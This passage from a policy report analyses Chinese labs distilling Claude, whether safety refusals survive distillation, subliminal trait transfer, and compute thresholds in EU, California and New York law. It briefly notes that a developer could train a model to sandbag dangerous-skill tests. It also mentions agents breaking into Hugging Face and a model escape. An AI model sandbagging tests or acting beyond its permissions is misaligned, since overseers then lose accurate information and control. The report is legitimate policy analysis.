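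Distillation is an ordinary technique, as the ministry says. But Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic had forbidden what it accuses Moonshot of doing. The ministry's reply, as Chen and Li report it, also does not address the fraudulent accounts. The dispute over fairness does not settle how much skill the copying transferred, which is what matters for the safety lead.

### How much the copying contributed

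If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 usable tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no average), the total would be 151 billion tokens. That is over three times the 45 billion tokens used to post-train the Olmo 3 family, but about 2.5 percent of the 5.93 trillion used to pre-train one of its models. Distillation on this scale could therefore supply most of a post-training dataset but could not replace pre-training.

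The number of exchanges shows how much the companies valued the data, but not how much they gained from it. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and in its February account it used the campaigns to argue for better defences and tighter export controls.

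In the widest independent look at the practice, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce and refine training material in languages other than Chinese.

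A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it saves computation. Once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can train on the answer as often as it likes, whereas a model learning by reinforcement might need many attempts to find the same solution.

The review shows that distillation is common in China. But most of the documented projects are small and openly published, and we cannot tell from them how much distillation improved Kimi or Qwen. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

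Technical writers tend to side with the second view. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from a frontier model are an excellent way to start teaching a student model to reason, but argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that stopping it wouldn't greatly hamper the laboratories. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February account, describes distillation today as one way of making synthetic data, which all developers need.

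Even Wildeford and Bearman, who support sanctions, call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. A laboratory has to combine the copied answers with its own training data, and the resulting model is not always better. But they also worry that if Chinese models owe part of their skill to American ones, their test scores make China's independent ability look greater than it is.

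Trends in test scores can't settle whether distillation narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy institute SCSP, estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The security agencies date the start of the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, so most of the narrowing may have come before them, and the gap widened while they continued.

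This is some evidence against the claim that distillation was the main cause, but it isn't decisive. The low point in January 2025 was R1, and the agencies say DeepSeek used distilled data for that model. Microsoft researchers had also seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. SCSP warns that the convergence does not establish a cause, because scores don't show which gains came from distillation and which came from China's own engineering.

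In July, Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenges the view that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. To beat the American models on that test, K3 must have got some of its ability from elsewhere, but it could still have learned a great deal from them. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

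Just Security's article on NSTM-4 acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. A House committee has advanced a bill that would require the US government to assess the role of distillation at each company.

### Lost teachers and lost chips

The best evidence so far is the reported delays at two of the accused companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, after copying became harder. Reuters reported the delays on 26 November 2026, citing people familiar with the companies' work. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one of these people says that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

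Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in foreign data centres. A US rule limiting this took effect on 19 November, at almost the same time as the first restriction. Suppliers now need a licence if a foreign data centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) from the German site KIberblick.

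| Company | Effect of safeguards against distillation | Possible effect of the chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Part of the reason GLM-5.5 slipped from November to a planned release at the end of the year | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Slower work, by an unknown amount | Interval between major models grows from 6 months to 12 or more if the company loses all foreign computing |

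Z.ai had therefore been delayed by a month or two when the rule began, and safeguards explain only part of that delay. The feared loss of chips would delay Moonshot by at least six months. Chips appear to matter more than safeguards, but Moonshot's delay is a worst-case forecast, while Z.ai's has already happened. All the figures come from anonymous insiders.

The chip limit is a serious one for pre-training. By the estimate in the previous section, Kimi K2.5 took about 4 million GPU-hours. On 750 chips, that would be

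4,000,000 / 750 ≈ 5,300 hours, or more than seven months

and Kimi K3 is a larger model. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development, KIberblick reports, citing The Information. Z.ai is less exposed, because it has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips.

The two losses also make each other worse. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, where δ is the fraction of the gap that a follower closes each month by learning from the leader, the gap stops changing when it reaches

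(leader's monthly progress − follower's own research) / δ

Suppose the leader gains 1.2 index points a month, the follower's own research adds 0.8, and δ is 5 percent. The gap then settles at 0.4/0.05, or 8 points. Better safeguards that halved δ would widen the gap to 16 points, as would a chip shortage that halved the follower's own research. Both together would widen it to 32. Only the leader's pace comes from data (Epoch AI's 14 points a year), and the gap would take years to reach the new levels. The fraction δ also includes published papers, open models and staff who change employers, so safeguards against distillation probably reduce it by much less than half.

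The companies have already begun to adapt. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot has started distilling from Google's and Meta's newest models. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as models three or four times as large. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. The November reports fit this prediction, since Moonshot and Z.ai are both independent laboratories.

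### Whether refusals come with the copy

Anthropic argued in February that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and in September it said outright that the safeguards do not transfer. For some safeguards this is true by definition. Anthropic runs filters around Claude that block certain requests, and training on Claude's answers could not reproduce those filters. But Claude writes its own refusals, so a distilled model could learn to imitate them.

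Whether a copy inherits its teacher's safety depends mainly on the examples used to train it. A laboratory that asks the teacher for computer programs gives its student few refusals or none to learn from. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) tested such a case by training Llama 3 8B on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model. The researchers then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the copy and the original Llama. The copy gave unsafe answers to 43, the teacher to 33 and the original Llama to 23. Copying therefore made Llama much less safe, although the teacher's own results show that it had little safety to pass on.

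*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of loss in several model families. The students could already refuse harmful requests, but distillation on harmless tasks made them more likely to comply, even as they got better at the tasks. The choice of template, the fixed text that surrounds each request, made the loss worse. The experiments trained only small sets of added parameters, so the size of the effect may differ when a company retrains a whole model.

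A third study, *DART* (2026), concerns questions in which a person's demographic group may or may not be relevant. The student model learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that had kept the teacher's answers inoffensive. The researchers then audited the student's answers and retrained it to fix the harmful ones. The final model was more accurate than the original, at 69 percent against 39, and its answers were less toxic. The loss could be reversed, as it was in the small open models that Claude agents repaired.

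Safety does transfer when someone tries to copy it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained student models on reasoning about safety written by teacher models. The students became safer, but how much depended on the teacher, and a gap between teacher and student remained. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half of its general usefulness when trained with a poor teacher that had 1.5 billion parameters.

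Safety training doesn't inevitably make models refuse harmless requests either, though it usually does. *SafeSteer* (2026) pushed a teacher model so far towards refusal that it rejected nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student models learned to be safer without picking up this habit.

Safety examples written by a model from another family may weaken a model's reasoning too much to be worth using. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), two small reasoning models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, wrote safety examples for each other. The DeepSeek model's harm score fell by 14.3 points, but the Qwen model lost 22.6 points on reasoning. A Chinese laboratory that copied Claude's refusals into its own model might face a similar trade-off, though nobody has tested this on models of that size.

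Anthropic's claim is therefore right about what usually happens. But the studies show only that distillation transfers what the examples contain, not that it cannot transfer safety. DeepSeek, for instance, seems to have used distillation to teach its models restraint on the subjects that mattered to it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

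The finished Chinese models have some safeguards. Kimi K2.5's perfect score on HarmBench implies that its developer added safety training or preserved some from another source. The safety of the model a customer gets depends on that work at least as much as on the distillation.

The teacher's safeguards can also limit what a student learns. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to collect examples of computer security work from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less protected. But this protection is incomplete. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or computer security even if the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because better general reasoning improves performance there too.

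### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student model can also learn traits that its examples don't visibly contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those lists, then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies could pass in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the lists.

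The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. A short calculation shows why. Let the two models start with identical parameters, and let some training shift the teacher's parameters by a small amount t. Its outputs on any text then change by about J·t, where the matrix J records how strongly each parameter affects each output. A student that takes one small training step to match those outputs shifts its own parameters by

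s = η · Jᵀ · J · t

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is

s · t = η · |J·t|²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, imitation moves the student in the teacher's direction or at least not away from it. That direction includes whatever made the teacher love owls. If the student started from different parameters, its own J would be different and the result would no longer hold. The calculation covers a single small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

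*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the original work established the effect but did not measure how it grows as the teacher becomes more compromised. The study therefore changed a teacher's internal activations to weaken its refusals by adjustable amounts.

Claude does not share a base model with Kimi, Qwen or GLM, so subliminal learning is unlikely to pass Claude's good habits or hidden faults to them. Subliminal learning probably matters little for weak supervision too, because a small supervisor and a large student cannot have the same parameters, even within one model family. The danger is greatest when a developer trains one of its models on the outputs of another built from the same base, or when an outsider does this with two versions of the same open-weight model. In these cases, filtering the text for harmful content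 would give less protection than it seems to.

### A teacher abroad or a small model at home

Distillation requires a good base model, the chips to train it, and continued access to a better model. Weak supervision also requires a good base model, but the supervisor can be a free model that the follower runs on its own computer. The chip rule would barely restrict weak supervision at the scale of the published experiments. Even the reinforcement learning behind Direct-OPD used only 32 chips.

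Distillation can also supply examples of work that neither the student nor a weak supervisor could do. A student that can't finish a long programming task can learn from how Claude finished one. But a distilled skill remains tied to the teacher's level on the tasks the laboratory chose to copy, so further progress requires better teachers or the laboratory's own research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that companies with little computing power will find new methods faster than those with a lot.

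To hinder distillation, Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, blocks suspicious requests, asks some users to prove their identity and shows summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning. Frontier developers can also withhold a model from the general public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which are restricted in this way. The three security agencies suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, though honest customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers.

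These defences depend on other companies. Moonshot's move to Google and Meta suggests that a copier will go to whichever good model is easiest to reach. American developers share some information about the campaigns, but Just Security notes that uncertainty about competition law has limited this. Lambert observes that a developer can now distill from good open-weight models instead of from Claude or GPT. This is legal if the licence permits it, and no American company can stop it by closing an account. But distilling from open-weight models can't by itself bring a follower up to the closed frontier.

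A frontier developer has no comparable defence against weak supervision, because the follower sends it no requests. The campaigns are still evidence against the idea that weak supervision is nearly as good as strong supervision. Alibaba makes both large and small Qwen models, so it was better placed than almost anyone to use weak supervision, yet Anthropic attributes the largest known distillation campaign to it. But some of the best weak-supervision methods appeared only in July 2026, so Alibaba may not have had time to adopt them.

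Several of the laboratories used Claude to grade answers, and they could probably replace that grading, since small models can already rank chat replies. They also took Claude's worked solutions to long programming tasks, which nothing in the weak-supervision experiments could replace.

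## Compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

Weak supervision runs on rented hardware, and no frontier developer can cut off access to it, but a government could impose duties on whoever uses the method. The fourth premise is that current law imposes no such duties, because its main rules for frontier AI apply only above a threshold of training computation. That threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

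### Why laws count operations

Legislators want to identify the most powerful models early, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. Developers know in advance roughly how much computation a training run will take, because they have to reserve the chips. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models.

The usual estimate, which *Scaling Laws as Governance Clocks* also uses, is

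FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about four more. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took

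6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a thirtieth of the EU's line.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the compute estimate. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. With roughly 30 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

Performing 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million. These estimates use the earlier figures for Kimi K2.5 of 400 trillion operations a second per GPU and two dollars per GPU-hour.

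The rule works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model also has to generate its own attempts. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the running time. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act gives both methods, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

### The EU's presumption and its one-third test

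The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. Providers of ordinary models mainly have to produce documentation, including a technical description, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than about 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider can contest this. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as parameter count and dataset size.

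The total includes post-training. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) lists pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A company that keeps improving its own model therefore adds to the same total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later training by the original provider never creates a new model.

Under a separate test, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and that the new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

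The delta learning recipe, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the answers of two small Qwen models, shows how high the bar is. Meta pre-trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If each of the 265,000 answer pairs has about 1,500 tokens, the tuning takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 265,000 × 1,500 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

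which is some 12,600 times too little. DPO also runs every answer through an untuned copy of the student, and the two small models have to write the answers in the first place. With both included, the total is about 2.7 × 10¹⁹, still roughly 9,000 times too little. The team would need billions of pairs to reach a third.

The reported running time, 11 to 16 hours on eight GPUs, gives a higher figure of up to 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second. The GPUs probably ran well below that speed, but even this upper figure is about 1,300 times below the threshold.

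Other cheap methods from earlier sections also fall below the compute thresholds. The table's figures for the two reinforcement learning jobs are calculated at the full theoretical speed of their A100 chips, so they overstate the computation used.

| Job | FLOP | A third of the original training | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the 8B Llama model on the two Qwen models' answers | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 12,600 times |
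| Transferring reinforcement learning gains to Qwen3-1.7B | At most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²³ | At least 3,400 times |
| The 160-hour reinforcement learning run on a 1.5B model | At most 5.7 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²² | At least 10 times |
| A month of retraining Kimi K3 on 320 GPUs | 3.3 × 10²³ | At least 1.9 × 10²⁴ | At least 6 times |

The last row assumes that Kimi K3 took at least as much computation to train as the smaller Kimi K2.5. If the start-up couldn't find or estimate the true figure, it would have to use a fallback threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The month of retraining would use a tenth of the first figure and ten times the second. Oddly, the start-up would then be a provider only if Kimi K3 did not count as having systemic risk.

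The test also applies to each modification separately. If five companies successively improve an open-weight model, each using a tenth of its original computation, then on a plain reading none of them becomes a provider, even though together they have added half the original amount.

### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started training such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computation on it. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and tunes it is therefore not a frontier developer unless its own training also exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

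Frontier developers have to publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

The revenue threshold rose while the bill was in the legislature. It was first set at $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists a higher figure among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Z.ai, which had $105 million in revenue in 2025, would have met the original threshold but falls below the final one.

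New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with different tests. A frontier model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, and the Act imposed duties on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act uses California's $500 million revenue test and takes effect in January 2027. The changes were modeled on California's definition, so later fine-tuning by the developer probably counts toward the compute threshold in New York too.

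The June 2025 version also counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had distilled it from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. New York later aimed to match California's law, which has no such clause, so New York probably dropped the clause.

Even in its original form, the clause would have covered few followers. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, whereas weak supervision uses a smaller model to train a larger one. A laboratory that distilled Claude would have been covered only if that Claude model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train and the laboratory had spent $100 million on frontier models. For comparison, Kimi K2.5 took about $8 million of GPU time.

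CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that both state laws put duties only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that rent out computing power. That would have helped the state find large training runs but would have done little to reveal a job on eight GPUs.

### Which followers have duties

The table shows how the three laws apply to a weakly supervised model, a distilled model and a retrained open-weight model. It covers only the rules for general-purpose and frontier models. The AI Act has separate rules for risky uses, such as screening job applicants, and these don't depend on how much computation went into the model.

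| Follower | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group that tunes an 8B open model with two smaller ones | No duties as a provider | None | None |
| Chinese laboratory that pre-trains a model with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and post-trains it on Claude's answers | Documentation if it offers the model in the EU; more if the Commission designates the model | None | None |
| Start-up that retrains Kimi K3 for a month | Normally none | None | None |

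In the second row, the laboratory has duties in the EU because it made the base model, and the copying hardly affects them. If it trained on 151 billion tokens of Claude's answers, the amount assumed earlier for Alibaba's campaign, it would add

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (151 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² FLOP

or half a percent of its total. The work Claude did to write the answers might count as synthetic data generation. The recital doesn't mention the computation that went into training Claude.

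Even if New York kept its distillation clause, the heavier duties would apply only to laboratories with more than $500 million in revenue. Alibaba is far above that threshold, but Z.ai is below it.

Companies that modify a model are most likely to have duties if they use a lot of compute to do so. According to the reported figures, Cursor's post-training of Composer 1.5 took well over a third of the compute used to train the original model, so Cursor would probably count as the provider of a general-purpose model if it offers Composer in the EU.

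The fourth premise therefore holds for nearly all the cheap training in the earlier sections. But a follower covered by these laws would not necessarily have a safer model. An ordinary provider in the EU mainly has to document its work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three sets a minimum refusal rate. Only the EU's duties for models with systemic risk directly require a provider to reduce risks, and they leave much of the method to the provider.

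For the same reason, the laws probably slow the leaders very little. OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing safety frameworks and test results before any of these laws required it. A follower that SB 53 doesn't cover avoids some paperwork and legal risk, but it doesn't save months of work.

### Frontier models below the line

The 10²⁶ thresholds can also miss models at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan says that these include some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of their computation have typically been too high. In a forum discussion the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".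 The post also cites a later clarification on social media that the figures include reinforcement learning.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and that several Opus models took less. If he is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under California's SB 53 and must have a framework, but many of the law's duties apply model by model. Anthropic would have to publish a report for a new Fable model but not for an Opus model below the threshold, though it publishes one anyway. The definition of a critical safety incident also mostly refers to frontier models, so an escape by such an Opus model might not count as one.

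A developer whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ would have no duties under SB 53, however capable the models were. OpenAI's GPT-5 may have been below that threshold, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 and most of the Claude models are probably above the EU's threshold, unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth of 10²⁶.

A developer can also stay below the threshold by distilling its own models. Suppose it uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model for internal use only, then uses 5 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller one on the large model's outputs. California's definition counts the training of the smaller model and any later changes to it, but doesn't mention the training of the large model. The developer could then sell the smaller model to millions of people without it counting as a frontier model, even though much of its ability came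 from a training run well above the threshold. New York's original distillation clause would have closed this gap for developers but done little about the foreign campaigns.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If these cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor g each year, then after t years a model that once took C operations takes

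C / gᵗ

With g = 3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ after about two years and one month. Nesov gives a similar example using the methods that appeared in 2026. If those methods are about three times as efficient and Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could now make an equally good model with 10²⁶.

A legislature that wanted to keep covering models with the same abilities would therefore have to lower its threshold over time. But growing budgets and faster chips push more and more models over any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models. Raising them would exempt more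 of the models that reach the same abilities with less compute.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but as the frontier advanced, the law would stop covering new models at older levels of ability, even if they were still dangerous. A developer six months behind the leader could eventually fall outside the law because the leader had trained a much larger model.

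These forecasts depend on outside estimates of computation, which Kaplan says have been too high for Claude. If they are also too high for other developers' models, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expected. The disclosure also shows that a regulator can't rely on such estimates to find out whom the law covers and has to ask the developer.

The disclosure matters for the time lead as well as the law. At 10²⁶ operations, a frontier-level training run costs about $140 million in GPU time, which many large companies could pay. They would still need Anthropic's secret algorithms and the computation for the experiments that produced them. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But if the algorithms spread, the computation needed for the final run would hold followers back less than people had assumed.

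Participants in the forum discussion similarly concluded that, under international agreements to limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, a secret project could do more with unmonitored chips than the planners had expected. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need, which the disclosure doesn't include.

### The case for a crude filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which supports thresholds, argues that regulators should use training compute to identify models that may need attention, not to measure danger. Regulators would then use tests and risk assessments to decide what, if anything, the developer has to do. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures.

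Training compute has practical advantages as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training begins, so both the developer and the regulator know early whether the law will apply. The calculation takes little work, and the regulator can check the developer's figure against records of rented chips. Hiding a large training run would require falsifying those records, whereas a developer can get around a test of dangerous skills by training the model to score badly on it.

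The compute threshold also puts the duties on the companies that make base models, which makes sense because most of a tuned model's abilities come from its base. The maker decides what to leave out of the training data, how thoroughly to test the model and whether to release its weights. Followers can't, for example, do the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. If the law applied to everyone who tunes a model, a regulator would have to deal with thousands of students and small businesses, most of whom make nothing dangerous.

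This defence only works if the threshold covers the companies whose base models followers use. The American thresholds mostly don't. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. When SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below the threshold, although tests by CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

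*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From 2027, the state's technology department must report every year on whether to change the law's definitions. But SB 53 gives no agency the power to extend the law to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

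The European Commission could designate an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 as posing systemic risk, even though it took only a little over half the computation at which the EU presumes such risk. The company would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks if it offers the model in the EU. However, the Commission is likely to learn of a model's abilities only after its release. By then anyone may have downloaded it, so designation would be more useful for the next version.

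### Tests of capability

A law could instead apply to any model that reaches a certain level of skill, however much compute its training used. Such a rule would cover a model trained by weak supervisors if that training made it dangerous, and it would not weaken as algorithms improved.

A threshold based on test scores would need reliable tests, though. GLM-5.2 did far better on public maths and science tests than on CAISI's private programming test, so a threshold based on the public tests would have overstated its ability. A private test would be harder to train for, but developers could not check for themselves whether the law applied to them, and someone would have to run the test on every model that might plausibly meet the threshold.

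Open-weight models raise a further problem because others can make them more capable after release. A fair test would have to measure how capable others could make the model, as OpenAI tried to do in its worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b. A start-up without OpenAI's training tools would find this very hard to do before each release.

Pre-training loss is a measure somewhere between computation and skill. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity.

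Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures the result of pre-training rather than the compute used, so a more efficient algorithm doesn't help a developer stay within the limit. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A loss limit would therefore cover an efficiently trained base model but not anything done to it afterwards, including weak supervision and distillation during post-training. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, since some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

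SB 53 already partly combines compute and capability criteria. It uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must have a framework, and the framework must explain how the company decides, using thresholds it sets itself, whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

Some gaps in coverage are unrelated to compute. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Pho doesn't attribute this to the 10²⁶ compute threshold. Several of SB 53's categories of critical incident require a death or an injury, and the break-in caused neither. Testing the model's capabilities would not have made the incident reportable.

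### Rules for the developer as a whole

Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of individual models. A law could cover everything trained by any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research. It would then not matter whether a particular Claude model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations or 12 × 10²⁵. The law could also cover security and internal use, which concern the whole company. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one would likewise apply to frontier laboratories.

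Such a law would fix the problem that Kaplan's disclosure exposed, but it would not cover most followers. The university group and the start-up spend far too little to qualify. A spending test might catch Alibaba, if the law could reach a company based in China.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Newsom's request, shaped SB 53. It was sceptical of general thresholds based on a developer's size. Among measures of cost, it preferred computation, ideally combined with other measures. A company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. A new laboratory may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it earns anything, and so fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, while a large retailer that tunes a small chatbot would exceed it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still list which companies to cover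 among the choices California has to make in implementing SB 53.

California may now go further. In November 2026, its Governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would write the standards, and independent testers would check each company's compliance during training, development and deployment. The recommendations also include a power to order an emergency shutdown. California has already passed a law on independent organisations that verify AI systems, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors.

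This comes closest of the current proposals to covering weak supervision. If the standards apply to every AI company regardless of how much computation it uses, the start-up that retrains Kimi K3 will have to meet them. A requirement to test refusals after each round of tuning would suit such a company, because ordinary preference tuning can unintentionally weaken refusals, as it did in the OLMo experiments. This testing would also be fairly cheap. But requiring every small company to run the full set of safety tests would impose the costs that the revenue threshold was meant to avoid.

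The recommendations are not yet law, and a shutdown order works only on a model the company controls. Once a start-up publishes a model's weights, others can keep running copies on their own computers.

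## What developers do with a lead, and when rivals catch up

Current laws impose no duties on most followers and barely slow the leaders, so a frontier developer largely decides for itself how to use a lead. How much a follower harms safety by catching up depends on that choice.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

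A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

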